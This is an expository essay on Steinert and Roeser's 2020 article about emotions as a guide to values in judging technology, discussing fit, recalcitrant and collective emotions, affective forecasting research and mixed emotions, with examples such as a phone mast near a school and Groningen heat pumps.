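# Steffen Steinert and Sabine Roeser on emotions, values and technology

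## Why emotions might reveal what is at stake in a technology

*Emotions, values and technology* (2020), an article by Steffen Steinert and Sabine Roeser, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, is about what those who have to judge a technology can learn from people's emotions about it. Steinert and Roeser agree with ethicists who think that a person who is angry or afraid about a technology usually cares about something it affects, and that it is worth finding out what. Experts, by contrast, have often attributed heated public debates about nuclear power, genetic modification or vaccination to ignorance. The article discusses aspects of emotion that supporters of the ethicists' view had overlooked.

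Roeser, a professor of ethics, has written on moral knowledge and intuition and on the ethics of nuclear energy, climate change and public health. Steinert was a postdoctoral researcher in the section she headed and had previously worked on robots and brain-computer interfaces. The article came out of a Dutch project on values and moral emotions in innovation. According to the University of Groningen, the project ran from July 2015 to the end of 2020 and brought the two philosophers together with four Groningen researchers in environmental psychology. The group wanted guidelines for innovations that the public would accept and that could be justified ethically. In June 2019, Steinert presented the work to the project's commercial partners under the heading "blind spots and dark sides of emotions", according to the university's report, *Project meeting* (2019). The discussion ended with a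 call for simple, practical recommendations.

The article appeared in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. Responsible innovation means developing technology with early, explicit attention to its social and moral effects and to the people affected. In value sensitive design, a related design method, designers study what stakeholders value through interviews, surveys and focus groups, and build those values into the technology. Both depend on finding out what people value, but people do not always have an answer ready when an interviewer asks. Emotions offer another way to find out, and Roeser had already argued for bringing them into value sensitive design.

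Steinert and Roeser open by surveying a growing literature on emotion, including studies of fear in the diagnosis of dementia and of emotion in large research collaborations. They argue that this literature had paid too little attention to four things: emotions that persist despite contrary beliefs, predictions of future feelings, mixed emotions, and emotions that groups share. Researchers who overlook these may get an incomplete picture of what people value, or let a distorted emotion guide a decision.

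### What counts as an emotion

The article characterises emotions by a combination of features. An emotion has an object, as when people are angry with someone or disappointed in something. It also involves an appraisal, or evaluation, of that object, so a frightened person sees a thing as dangerous. Steinert and Roeser leave open the disputed question of whether the appraisal is part of the emotion or comes just before it. Emotions also motivate people to act. A parent who fears for a child's life tends to protect the child or get away from the danger. Finally, emotions are felt, and fear feels different from sadness.

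People often use "emotion" and "feeling" as synonyms, which Steinert and Roeser advise against. Hunger, for example, is a feeling but not an emotion. A racing heart may accompany fear, but fear also includes an appraisal of the situation as dangerous. Moods differ from emotions because they lack a concrete object. Somebody can be gloomy all day about nothing in particular. This difference matters when studying a technology, because an interviewer learns much more about a wind farm from a resident's indignation at how the council approved it than from her gloomy mood.

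### From the emotion to the value

Emotions are connected to values through appraisal. People value their safety, are attached to other people and take an interest in things. These concerns shape how they see a situation, which is why the philosopher Robert Roberts calls emotions "concern-based construals". Someone who did not care about safety would not see a speeding car as a threat. An emotion is therefore a sign that its object bears on a concern, and many concerns reflect values such as fairness or autonomy. An observer can reason back from the emotion to the appraisal, then to the concern and the value.

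For example, Sven Nyholm, a philosopher then at Utrecht, recalls newspaper reports of Arizonans who threw rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres after one operated by Uber hit and killed a local person (*In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, 2020). One man said he did not want to be the companies' "real-world mistake". Anger presents its object as an offence, and here the offence seems to be experimenting on people who had never agreed to it. If so, the value behind the anger is something like autonomy or fair treatment, and an estimate of deaths per mile would not have revealed that this value was at stake.

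Cost-benefit analysis in its usual form has the same gap. It adds up expected harms and gains, so it rates two projects with equal totals as equal, even if one places all the risk on people who receive none of the benefit. Roeser's essay in *The Philosophers' Magazine* links particular emotions to what this sum leaves out. Indignation can be a response to risks imposed on people against their will, and sympathy and compassion can alert people to an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Fear may reflect concern about unforeseen consequences, and enthusiasm can indicate that a technology would improve people's lives. An economist could reply that an analyst can give extra weight to harms that fall on the poor, or count consent. Roeser, in *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, grants that quantitative methods can be broadened, but holds that this takes emotional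 and ethical reflection, since somebody must first notice what the methods omit.

Steinert and Roeser's phrase "gateway to values" covers two claims: a psychological one, that a person's emotions show what that person values, and a moral one, that emotions help people grasp what is in fact unfair, cruel or worth protecting. A driver's rage at a speed camera is good evidence that he values driving fast, but no evidence that speed limits are unjust. In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility* (2023), Roeser and Steinert make the moral claim explicitly and call emotions a potential source of moral wisdom. In the 2020 article, they rely more on the psychological claim, though they also hold that emotions should inform judgements about which risks are morally acceptable.

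### The dual-process view

Much research on risk has taken a less favourable view of emotion. According to dual process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised, people think in two ways. System 1 is fast, intuitive and emotional, and it is useful but unreliable. System 2 is slow, deliberate and analytical, and it can correct System 1's mistakes. The psychologist Paul Slovic applies this theory to danger, treating "risk as feeling" as a useful shortcut that "risk as analysis" has to correct. Roeser reads the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as going further and recommending that policy follow System 2 and avoid emotion.

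Roeser finds a puzzle in this research. Slovic's studies showed that laypeople's judgements of risk include ethical considerations that experts' calculations leave out, from which several scholars concluded that laypeople have a legitimate rationality of their own. Later work showed that the same judgements are largely emotional, which makes them suspect on the dual-process view. Her solution is to drop the assumption that emotion and reason are opposites, since laypeople may notice unfairness *because* they respond emotionally.

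Roeser argues that governments tend either to dismiss public emotion and follow the experts, which she calls the technocratic pitfall, or to give in to it without discussion, which she calls the populist pitfall. Her example of the populist pitfall is Germany's decision to end its nuclear programme after the Fukushima accident of 2011, which she says was made without any public debate. She instead proposes emotional deliberation, in which public discussion of risk starts from the participants' emotions and examines the values behind them. In a debate on nuclear power, experts tend to stress how improbable a meltdown is, and laypeople how terrible it would be. Under her proposal, participants would discuss that difference, along with the burden of radioactive waste on future generations.

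Roeser supports her claim that practical judgement needs emotion with the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients who lost the capacity for emotion through brain damage. Their intelligence was intact, but they could no longer make sensible moral and practical decisions in concrete situations. In *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, Hayenhjelm (2020) accepts that these cases support a role for emotion in reading a situation and knowing how to act in it, but doubts that they show as much about abstract moral knowledge. Her doubt matters for technology policy because the people at risk may be far away or not yet born.

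The two camps are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Roeser agrees that emotions can rest on factual mistakes and bias, and she wants science, logic and further emotions such as compassion to check them. But she rejects the view that analysis should always correct emotion and never the other way round. A dual-process theorist could accept that emotions sometimes pick up considerations that a formal model lacks, and still hold that analysis should do the weighing. The main disagreement is over whether people can weigh fairness against, say, cheap electricity without any emotional grasp of what unfairness is like for those who suffer it.

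### A test with heat pumps

Experiments can test the psychological half of the argument. Steinert and Roeser base it on *Emotional responses to energy projects*, a 2018 paper by Perlaviciute, Steg and colleagues, co-written by Roeser. The Groningen psychologists' model predicts that an innovation produces positive emotions in people whose values it agrees with and negative emotions in people whose values it conflicts with.

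Contzen, Handreke and colleagues (2021), in *Emotions towards a mandatory adoption of renewable energy innovations*, tested this on homeowners in a neighbourhood of the city of Groningen. Zierl (2021), in *Successfully introducing innovations*, reports that the researchers picked houses at random and handed out questionnaires. All respondents read that the municipality wanted to replace gas heating with heat pumps. Some then read that it was considering requiring every homeowner to install one, and the others that it was considering an information campaign. Ninety-seven people returned usable answers.

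Respondents saw the obligation as a greater threat to their freedom, which led to stronger negative and weaker positive emotions. People with strong egoistic values, who care most about their own resources and standing, reported stronger negative emotions, particularly towards the obligation. Those with strong biospheric values, who care about nature for its own sake, reported stronger positive emotions, but only towards the voluntary campaign. This surprised the researchers, who had expected them to welcome the obligation because it would cut more carbon dioxide. Respondents thought both options were equally good for the climate, which probably explains why those with strong biospheric values did not feel more positive about the obligation. Contzen and colleagues call the result partial support for their model.

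This evidence is modest. The sample was small and came from one neighbourhood, the negative emotions were weak, and the link between values and emotions is a correlation, because the researchers could vary the policy but only measure the values. The study also used values to explain emotions, whereas an ethicist who treats emotion as a gateway has to infer values from emotions, which is harder. A homeowner in Groningen might have been annoyed by the expense, the compulsion or both, and the ethicist would have to ask which.

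Later research on a larger scale supports the part about freedom. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,306 Germans and found that enforced green restrictions would provoke strong negative responses because they "restrict freedom". AlphaGalileo's *Public Support for the Energy Transition Is Driven by Emotions* reports that University of Geneva researchers compared fifty possible predictors of support for energy policies and found that the general feeling towards a policy was the strongest. Emotions are therefore important for predicting support, but this result doesn't show whether they are any guide to what a policy gets right or wrong.

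### Two objections to Roeser's theory

Roeser defends the moral claim in full in her 2018 book *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*. Ethical intuitionists hold that people know some moral truths directly, without inferring them from other beliefs. They traditionally attributed this knowledge to reason, but Roeser attributes it to emotions, which she takes to be affective and cognitive at the same time. She compares emotions with sight. Sight gives a person a belief about a thing's colour, which counts as knowledge if it is true and well founded. Feeling indignation can similarly yield knowledge of an injustice. In the book, Roeser also commits herself to moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone believes.

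Nyholm considers Roeser's moral realism both controversial and unnecessary. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he thinks it enough that people can reason about a moral issue and conclude that one side has the stronger case. Roeser replies in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions: Reply to Critics* (2020). She concedes that one can adopt her views on moral knowledge and risk without the realism, but thinks it strengthens them. She points out that a racist may argue coherently from the premise that people are of unequal worth, and she wants to be able to say that the premise is false.

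The example works against anyone who makes coherence the only test of a moral view, but less clearly against Nyholm, who can say that the racist has no good reasons for his premise. Roeser also agrees with Nyholm that people can't settle a dispute by telling an opponent that his moral perception is defective, so moral realism would make little difference in an actual deliberation.

Steinert, who was writing the blind-spots article with Roeser at the time, raised his objection in the same book symposium. He asked whether emotions are people's only access to basic moral beliefs. If people also have intuitions without emotion, like a mathematician's grasp of an axiom, why should emotions have the privileged place in public deliberation? He added that a simpler theory would recognise only one kind of intuition, and that the comparison with axioms suggests the unemotional kind. Roeser replied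 that this comparison belongs to the older, rationalist intuitionism, and that she models moral intuition on perception. She accepted that purely rational intuitions may exist, but argued that moral intuitions are "paradigmatically" emotional and that even general principles grow out of concrete experiences, which tend to be emotional. She also thinks simplicity is overrated, because moral reality is messy.

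Hayenhjelm quotes the book as stating that moral emotions are *necessary* for moral knowledge, but in the reply Roeser says she argued that they are important rather than necessary, which is a reasonable retreat. On the weaker claim, Steinert's question keeps some force, because the case for giving emotions special attention then depends on how often they reveal something that unemotional reflection misses. Roeser's best answer is the practical point that institutions deciding about risk already make room for calculation and argument, but seldom for emotion.

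The argument of the blind-spots article doesn't depend on how these two disputes are settled. Steinert and Roeser stay neutral in it on whether emotions are judgements, cause them or result from them. They do need some standard by which an emotion can be mistaken. For fear, facts about the technology supply much of that standard, and for indignation at unfairness, Nyholm's good reasons would serve as well as Roeser's moral truths. The argument would also hold if moral intuitions could be unemotional, since Steinert and Roeser never claim in the article that emotions are the only source of moral insight. But it does depend on the dispute with the dual-process theorists. Steinert and Roeser advise that "rational" judgement should not automatically take precedence over emotion when people deliberate about a technology, which would be poor advice if analysis were always the better guide.

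## When an emotion about a technology is warranted

An emotion can show what a person values and still be mistaken about its object. Steinert and Roeser explain this by distinguishing an emotion's particular object from its formal object. The particular object is whatever someone is angry at or afraid of, such as a partner, a dog or a computer. The formal object is the evaluation that all emotions of one type share. Anger presents its object as offensive, and fear presents it as dangerous. An emotion is fitting if its particular object has that quality. Fear of a tiny dog is unfitting because the dog poses no danger.

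Facts about the dog settle that case. Annoyance is less straightforward, because a person who is annoyed at something sees it as falling short of a standard she expects it to meet. Someone who fumes at a ticket machine for taking four seconds to print a ticket may have her facts right and still expect too much. Timing the machine can't settle whether her annoyance fits, because that depends on what people can reasonably expect of ticket machines.

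### Fit and appropriateness

Some philosophers use "fitting" and "appropriate" interchangeably, but Steinert and Roeser distinguish them. An appropriate emotion is one that social norms permit, whether or not it is fitting. For example, it can be wrong to laugh at a funny joke. People learn these norms as they grow up and follow them partly because they would feel guilty or ashamed of having the wrong emotion. The norms vary with role and setting, and can change. Steinert and Roeser mention the expectation that women should not show rage, which recent writing has challenged. A chairman at a public hearing who tells a woman angry at a developer to calm down may be enforcing this norm, but her anger is still fitting if the developer wronged her.

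The article's notion of appropriateness is a little unstable. It ties appropriateness to social norms, yet people can object to laughter on moral grounds even when everyone in the room approves of it. The argument depends only on the point that neither a social nor a moral objection shows that an emotion misrepresents its object.

Fit also matters for the difference between acceptance, which is whether people adopt a technology, and acceptability, which is whether it is ethically justified. Unfitting fear can stop people from adopting a safe technology without making it less acceptable. But Steinert and Roeser warn against judging a fear unfitting too quickly. An assessor who looks only at measurable risks may call a fear unfounded when it rests on something the measurements leave out.

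### The device, its use and the decision

An emotion can be directed at a technology itself, at its use, or at the way it is introduced. A wind turbine's appearance belongs to the technology itself, while its effect on the environment belongs to its use. Both involve what Steinert and Roeser call substantive values. Procedural values concern the rules and decisions that surround a technology. Steinert and Roeser also count the fair distribution of risks and costs as procedural, which is debatable, since a fair procedure can produce an unfair distribution. An emotion may have several of these targets at once and fit only some of them.

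Suppose a town council allows a company to put up a mobile phone mast beside a primary school. The councillors decide in a closed meeting and publish the notice during the summer holidays. The mast's emissions are far below any level known to be harmful. When the parents find out in September, they are furious, and the council responds by sending them a table of field strengths.

Councillors who kept parents out of a decision about their children's school have plausibly wronged them, so the parents' anger fits the decision, but not the mast or its use for carrying phone calls. The table of field strengths addresses a complaint about safety, which may not be the parents' complaint. Lowering the emissions further would not remedy the wrong, but reopening the decision might. The heat pump survey in Groningen was similar in that every respondent read about the same device, and the proposed obligation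 to install it made their emotions more negative.

In practice the targets are hard to keep separate, because a feeling about one thing can affect judgements about another. Parents who distrust the council may come to see the mast as dangerous. As evidence, Steinert and Roeser cite a 2018 paper by Akin, Yeo and colleagues, who surveyed a representative sample of American adults about genetically modified organisms and products made with nanotechnology. People who saw genetic modification as risky were more likely to want labels on nanotechnology products. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, the survey covered nearly 3,000 people, and those who thought genetic modification beneficial were less likely to support such labels, even if they saw few benefits in nanotechnology.

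Akin and colleagues call this preliminary support for a spillover effect, in which people base their view of an unfamiliar technology on their view of a better-known one. But the result is a correlation, and it could arise without any spillover if some people generally want to know what is in the products they buy. A survey reported by NC State University also suggests that consumers want labels on genetically modified food and on nano-food for different reasons. Moreover, Akin and colleagues compared attitudes to two technologies and did not test whether anger at a decision makes a device seem worse. Steinert and Roeser say only that such an effect is plausible. If it occurs, the parents' fear of the mast would be unfitting but still informative, because it would have started with something the council did.

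### Emotions that persist against belief

Emotions usually fade when people learn that they were mistaken. A man who is angry with a colleague over a missing laptop stops being angry with her once he learns that another colleague took it. A recalcitrant emotion persists even though the person believes its object does not warrant it. The standard example is a passenger who is afraid of flying but sincerely believes it is safe.

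Steinert and Roeser follow the philosopher Sabine Döring, who holds that a person whose emotion conflicts with her judgment violates the rational requirement of coherence only if the emotion distorts her reasoning or influences her actions. On this view, someone who believes that driving is more dangerous than flying is not irrational for being afraid on a plane, but she would be if her fear led her to drive instead.

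If an emotion were a judgement, the frightened passenger would hold two contradictory beliefs about the plane. Armitage (2025), in *The Irrationality of Emotionally Recalcitrant Reasoning*, reports a consensus that this cannot be the right explanation of her irrationality. A call for papers from the philosophy journal *Synthese* lists several alternatives. Some philosophers find a milder kind of irrationality in the emotion, others find the fault in the reasoning it motivates, and a few join Döring in denying that recalcitrant emotions are inherently irrational. Roeser's own theory treats emotions as cognitive as well as affective, so she has to explain why the passenger isn't contradicting herself. The article avoids this difficulty by staying neutral on what emotions are.

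Steinert and Roeser are mainly concerned with what to conclude when an emotion conflicts with a belief, and they distinguish three possibilities. The belief may be right and the emotion wrong, as when someone fears flying but believes it is safe. The emotion may be right and the belief wrong, as when a man reasons his way to a selfish conclusion despite his sympathy for the people affected. Or both may be right, but about different aspects of the technology. For example, a mother may be right to believe that a phone mast's emissions are safe and also right to stay angry with the council.

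That last possibility is the most useful in practice, but it isn't strictly a case of recalcitrance. Her anger is about the decision, so it doesn't conflict with her belief about the mast. She seems inconsistent only to an interviewer who has mistaken what she is angry about. Steinert and Roeser's advice to look for a deeper concern therefore works partly by showing that some emotions were never recalcitrant.

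The advice is also risky, because an interviewer who assumes that every stubborn fear has a good reason will probably find one, whether or not it is the person's own. The proposed reason therefore needs some independent support. For example, if the mother is angry about the closed meeting, she should mind less about a mast that the council approved openly. This test is imperfect, since a recalcitrant anger might persist even if the approval had been open.

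Döring's condition concerns coherence, and a person can be coherent and wrong, so an ethicist can't use it to determine which of the possibilities holds. Someone who acts on a fitting emotion against a mistaken belief fails the condition but may do the right thing. Steinert and Roeser want emotions to correct judgements in such cases, so they can't treat every influence of a recalcitrant emotion as a fault.

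Recalcitrant emotions also make questionnaire answers hard to interpret. Suppose a resident has read the safety data for a hydrogen plant and believes them. When a survey asks her to rate the plant's safety from one to five, her fear lowers her answer to two, perhaps without her noticing. The researcher concludes that she doubts the data, and the operator sends her more information. Another resident with the same fear might report his considered belief and answer five. The researcher would then miss his fear and not expect him to protest. Steinert and Roeser support this concern with psychological research in which people's implicit attitudes differed from those they reported. This evidence is indirect, since an implicit attitude is not the same thing as a recalcitrant emotion. They recommend giving neither the stated belief nor the emotion automatic priority.

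### Emotions that groups share

People often share emotions in disputes over technology. Steinert and Roeser define a collective emotion as one that members of a group share and know that they share. Two hundred parents who each worry privately about a mast do not have a collective emotion, but they may come to have one if they meet in the school hall and discover that everyone is worried.

Steinert and Roeser take their account of what collective emotions do from the philosopher Mikko Salmela. Shared anger can create a group, as when strangers with the same grievance start a movement. It helps to maintain the group by bonding its members and alerting them to events that help or obstruct their common goal. It can also turn a loose gathering into a group whose members are committed to its ethos, meaning the beliefs, values and goals they hold as members. Salmela (2014), in *The functions of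 collective emotions in social groups*, adds that emotions can be collective to different degrees, and that the more collective ones do these things more effectively.

The effects can be bad for the members. Steinert and Roeser give the example of a public so afraid of terrorism that it supports more surveillance and loses some of its privacy.

Salmela sets two conditions for a collective emotion to be warranted. (He says "appropriate", but means what Steinert and Roeser call fitting.) First, members must feel it for a group reason, such as a threat to a concern they share. Second, the group ethos that supplies this reason must be rational. The members' beliefs must not contradict one another, and their desires must be possible to satisfy together and help achieve the group's goals. Members also must not adopt or maintain the ethos by ignoring available counterevidence.

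The second condition addresses cases such as a racist group's contempt for immigrants. The group's beliefs and values give its members a reason for contempt, so the contempt meets the first condition. Salmela still judges it unwarranted, because the members maintain their ethos by ignoring evidence against it.

This covers a racist who relies on false claims about crime, but not one who has the statistics right and holds that some people count for less. Steinert and Roeser admit in a note that an individual "can be rational and a racist" and that rationality in Salmela's sense may not suffice for moral correctness. Yet in the main text they say that an ethos may be irrational in his sense because it rests on unjustifiable values. The note is more accurate, because Salmela's criteria, as they report them, include no test of whether values are justifiable.

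Salmela's conditions also differ from the ordinary notion of fit. They test whether a group has good grounds for its emotion, and good grounds can lead people to a false conclusion. Steinert and Roeser say that collective fear, like individual fear, is fitting when there is a threat. Suppose a town fears a chemical plant because an inspector misread his instruments and published alarming figures. The residents have a group reason, their beliefs are coherent, and they have ignored nothing, so they meet Salmela's conditions even though the plant is safe.

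### Stuttgart 21 and conflicts over values

The article's one real example of a protest is the opposition to Stuttgart 21, a German railway project to replace the city's terminus with an underground through station. Steinert and Roeser cite the planning scholars Chan and Protzen, who refer to these protests when they argue that an unchecked conflict can develop a "centrifugal force" that distorts reasoning and delays a resolution. Steinert and Roeser think it plausible that collective emotions play a large part in this, but they offer no evidence about what the Stuttgart protesters felt.

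Their distinctions suggest that an investigator there would have to ask what each opponent was angry about. It could be the design of the station, the trains it would serve, or how politicians and the railway had made the decision, and an opponent could be right about one of these and wrong about another. Salmela's conditions would apply equally to supporters, who may also share an emotion and ignore evidence. Once each side has formed a group, an outsider can no longer treat the anger simply as a reaction to the railway, because it also helps to hold the group together.

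Steinert and Roeser add that conflicts over values tend to escalate more easily than conflicts of interest, citing the psychologists Kouzakova, Ellemers and colleagues (2012). Illes (2021) describes their study in *Between a rock and a hard place*, a Leiden thesis on mediation. Participants all faced the same disagreement, but some read that it stemmed from different values and others from competing claims to resources. Those who took it to be about values felt more personally involved and saw less common ground with their opponent. Illes draws on other research to link this to escalation, since the risk of escalation rises as people become more personally involved.

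Several of the same psychologists later used a similar method in *Coping with conflict* (Harinck and colleagues, 2018). They asked male students whether they would sublet a flat, then showed them a video of an opponent who disagreed about either whether subletting is fair or whether it is profitable. The researchers measured hormones in saliva before the dispute and about 25 minutes after it. Testosterone rose when the dispute was about money but not when it was about fairness, which they interpret as a sign that people feel better able to cope with disputes over resources. The usable samples came from only 35 young men responding to a recorded opponent, so the result may not apply to a real dispute such as a city divided over its station.

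Figures from actual mediation support this. Illes cites a 1996 study in which mediators succeeded in 70 per cent of resource conflicts and 50.4 per cent of ideological ones. The disputes also differed in other ways, so values may not explain the whole difference.

Anger seems to work differently in disputes about values than in disputes about interests. Harinck and Van Kleef found in *Be hard on the interests and soft on the values* (2012) that negotiators tend to concede to an angry opponent when interests are at stake, but not when values are. People also considered the anger more unfair in disputes about values. A fitting emotion can therefore fail to help the cause of the person who feels it. The parents at the school may have every reason to be angry with the council, but they may achieve more by not showing it.

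This research poses a problem for Roeser's emotional deliberation, which asks participants to bring out the values behind their emotions. Kouzakova and colleagues found that people felt less personally involved and saw more common ground when told to concentrate on interests rather than values. A mediator who wanted a settlement in Stuttgart might therefore steer the talks towards costs and timetables. Roeser could reply that a settlement reached by avoiding fairness may well be unfair. Illes describes a possible compromise for mixed disputes, a workshop in which the parties discuss their values before negotiating over resources. Nobody has shown that it would work in a conflict of Stuttgart's size.

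### When the parties disagree about values

In the cases so far, someone could tell whether there really was an offence or a danger. Madeleine Hayenhjelm doubts that Roeser's theory gives anyone grounds to do this for moral emotions. Whether fear of a snake is fitting depends on whether the snake is poisonous. But one observer may see cruelty where another sees justice, and each emotion may simply reflect what the observer already believed. Roeser wants reason and further emotions such as compassion to check the first reaction. Hayenhjelm objects that without a criterion of rightness, nobody can tell whether a check has improved on that reaction.

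Roeser replies that the moral truths people are trying to grasp provide a standard. People can get those truths wrong, as they could if they relied on reason alone, so they should deliberate and explore one another's viewpoints. She thinks agreement can be even more dangerous than disagreement, because it may blind a group to its own mistakes. She also thinks no single method can check everything. Observation tests factual claims and logic tests arguments, but testing a moral insight takes emotional sensitivity. Someone who denies that all people have equal worth might be unmoved by argument but still respond to an appeal to compassion.

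The reply explains what would make a moral emotion correct. Hayenhjelm had also asked how anyone could tell whether an emotion is correct, and Roeser offers a procedure that doesn't guarantee the right answer. Rival theories of moral knowledge also have to rely on fallible judgement, so the problem isn't specific to hers. It still limits how far people can settle a public dispute by appealing to whether an emotion fits its object.

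Suppose the councillors in the mast example defend the closed meeting by saying that voters elected them to make such decisions, and that a council that consulted every neighbourhood would never build anything. The parents answer that a council owes people a say in what it puts next to their children. Both sides know all the facts about the mast and the meeting. Both may also hold coherent views and ignore no evidence, so the parents' anger and the councillors' indignation at being called undemocratic could each satisfy Salmela's conditions. Whether the anger is fitting depends on whether the council committed an offence, which is what the two sides disagree about.

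Even fear can raise this difficulty. Two people may agree that a plant has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster but disagree about whether that makes it dangerous, because one of them gives more weight to catastrophes.

Moral realism doesn't remove the problem, and believing in objective values may make the discussion harder. Political Science Now's *Different Values, Different Consequences* summarises research in which disagreement over moralised values increased polarisation. The researchers attribute this to people regarding such values as universally true, which can make disagreement feel like a threat. Roeser pairs her realism with intellectual humility, but people in a dispute may adopt the realism without the humility.

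Asking whether an emotion fits can still narrow a dispute. It can separate the parents' complaint about the meeting from mistaken beliefs about radiation, and show the council that its table of field strengths did not address that complaint. The parents can also ask whether they would have been as angry if the council had rejected the mast in a closed meeting. If not, their objection is probably to the mast. If so, they and the councillors still have to argue about what a council owes the people it governs, because calling the anger fitting would only assert the parents' side of that argument.

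## Predicted feelings, mixed feelings and how to record them

The parents in the mast example are angry about a meeting that has already taken place. Responsible innovation should begin much earlier, often before anyone has used the technology. People interviewed about a technology that doesn't exist yet have to imagine living with it and predict how they would feel. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasting.

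Steinert and Roeser think that mistaken forecasts are a particular problem for the ethics of emerging technology. Nobody knows exactly how people will use such a technology or what harm it will do, so ethicists rely heavily on imagined futures. If they also treat emotions as evidence of values, much of their evidence is emotions that people only expect to have. Expected emotions also affect choices. In research that Steinert and Roeser cite, people chose the gambles they expected to enjoy most, and anticipated pride and guilt influenced environmental decisions.

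### How well people predict their feelings

The article's main source on forecasting is *Affective Forecasting* (2005), a review by the psychologists Wilson and Gilbert. People usually know whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long it will affect them. Wilson and Gilbert call this overestimation the impact bias.

In one of their examples, college students predicted how happy they would be a year after a random draw assigned them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the draw to make a large difference to their overall happiness, which they rated from 1 to 7. A year later, students in desirable and undesirable dormitories were almost equally happy. University teachers similarly overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after failing to get tenure.

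Wilson and Gilbert give two main explanations. First, people concentrate on the event and forget that other things will also occupy them. A football fan who imagines his team winning doesn't think about the car that needs fixing. Second, people fail to foresee how quickly they will explain an event to themselves and make the best of it. In one experiment, participants did not expect it to matter whether a single interviewer or a whole team rejected them for a job. Ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected by a single interviewer were less upset, presumably because one person's opinion is easier to dismiss.

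Shoppers who have just eaten, by contrast, underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists projection bias among known biases, describing it as people's tendency to exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. This bias could matter for a technology that changes what people want.

Steinert and Roeser infer that people are also bad at predicting their future evaluations. The dormitory study doesn't support this, because the students rated their general happiness, not their dormitories. A student can be as happy as her friends in other dormitories and still think her room is dreadful.

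### Is the error partly in the question?

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) challenge forecasting studies by distinguishing feeling unhappy in general from feeling unhappy about something. In a typical study, participants imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the event, they rate their general happiness, but the question doesn't mention the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that participants took the first question to be about how they would feel about the event. If so, the researchers were comparing answers to two different questions.

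They tested this on 394 American students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. Some predicted their happiness in general and others their happiness about the result, but the wording made almost no difference. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 and McCain's about 3.

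The wording of the question made a large difference after the election. Students who rated their happiness in general had overestimated the effect of the result, whichever candidate they preferred. Among those who rated their happiness about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted it accurately and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and actual happiness was 0.89 for the question about the result and 0.30 for the general one.

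Levine and colleagues then asked other students how they had understood the general question. Between 75 and 81 per cent, depending on the wording of the options, said they had taken it to be about the election. Clearing up the misunderstanding reduced the error in a further study, on exam grades. Students who did worse than they expected had predicted a general happiness of 4.4 out of 9 but reported 6.4. When other students first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their mood, the gap was two thirds smaller.

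Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They mainly criticized Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier studies, which they said omitted studies with contrary results, misclassified others, combined conditions meant to have opposite effects and contained coding mistakes. Their corrections changed some results considerably. For studies in which people rated their feelings about an event immediately, Levine and colleagues had found no overestimation, whereas Wilson and Gilbert calculated a moderate one of half a standard deviation.

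Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of these corrections and pointed out that only seven studies fell into that category. In their own experiment, some participants read a summary of a news story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their average was 4.9 on a nine-point scale. People who read the whole story and rated their feelings at once averaged 4.3, which was not reliably different. Those who watched a neutral two-minute video before rating their feelings averaged 2.9, so a short distraction made the predictions look far less accurate.

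Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general emotional state, and the two sides mostly disagree about feelings towards the event itself. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction five years later with how satisfied they turned out to be. Home buyers became more satisfied after moving in, but overestimated the long-term gain. This supports the impact bias outside the laboratory, but doesn't settle the disagreement, because the study measured satisfaction with life as a whole. Preliminary findings by Lench and Levine, summarised on Grantome, suggest that people exaggerate how often and how long they will feel an emotion but predict its intensity far better.

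Steinert and Roeser don't discuss this dispute, although it helps their case. Suppose a woman says that a planned wind farm will make her miserable. She is probably exaggerating if she means that her life will be worse all day long, but she may well be right if she means that she will resent the turbines whenever she looks at them. That resentment is also the better guide to what she values.

Even if Levine and colleagues are right, people who judge an unfamiliar technology may imagine the wrong thing, whereas the students they studied knew what an election or an exam was. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of a prospective dog owner who may correctly predict how he would feel about the faithful companion he pictures, but gets an animal that chews shoes.

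The other problem arises when people adapt and their forecasts prove too gloomy. Wilson and Gilbert report that people work harder to rationalise decisions they can't reverse and are often happier with them as a result. Residents might therefore be content with a wind farm ten years after a council forced it on them. A developer who predicted this correctly would have shown that residents would come to accept the wind farm, but not that building it was acceptable.

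### Mixed emotions and the electric car

People can have several emotions about a technology at once, such as sadness and anger. Steinert and Roeser cite studies in which films, music, pictures and advertisements made people report feeling both happy and sad, and one that seems to show happiness together with fear. These studies count against the common view that pleasant and unpleasant emotions exclude each other.

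Steinert and Roeser acknowledge considerable disagreement about how to interpret such results. A sceptic could say that viewers switch quickly between happiness and sadness, or that they are describing a film with happy and sad parts. The disagreement may not matter much for finding out what people value. A man who alternates between enthusiasm and worry about a new technology has two concerns, just as he would if he felt both at once. But it matters for the method, because an interviewer who asks only how he feels at that moment might record only one of the emotions.

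Steinert and Roeser suggest that mixed emotions can be a sign of conflicting values. They rely on a 2015 study by Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, which links mixed emotions to conflicts between goals, such as giving to charity and saving money. Many goals reflect values, so a conflict between goals may also be a conflict between values. But mixed emotions can have other causes. A driver may enjoy his new car and feel sad about selling the old one without being torn between two values.

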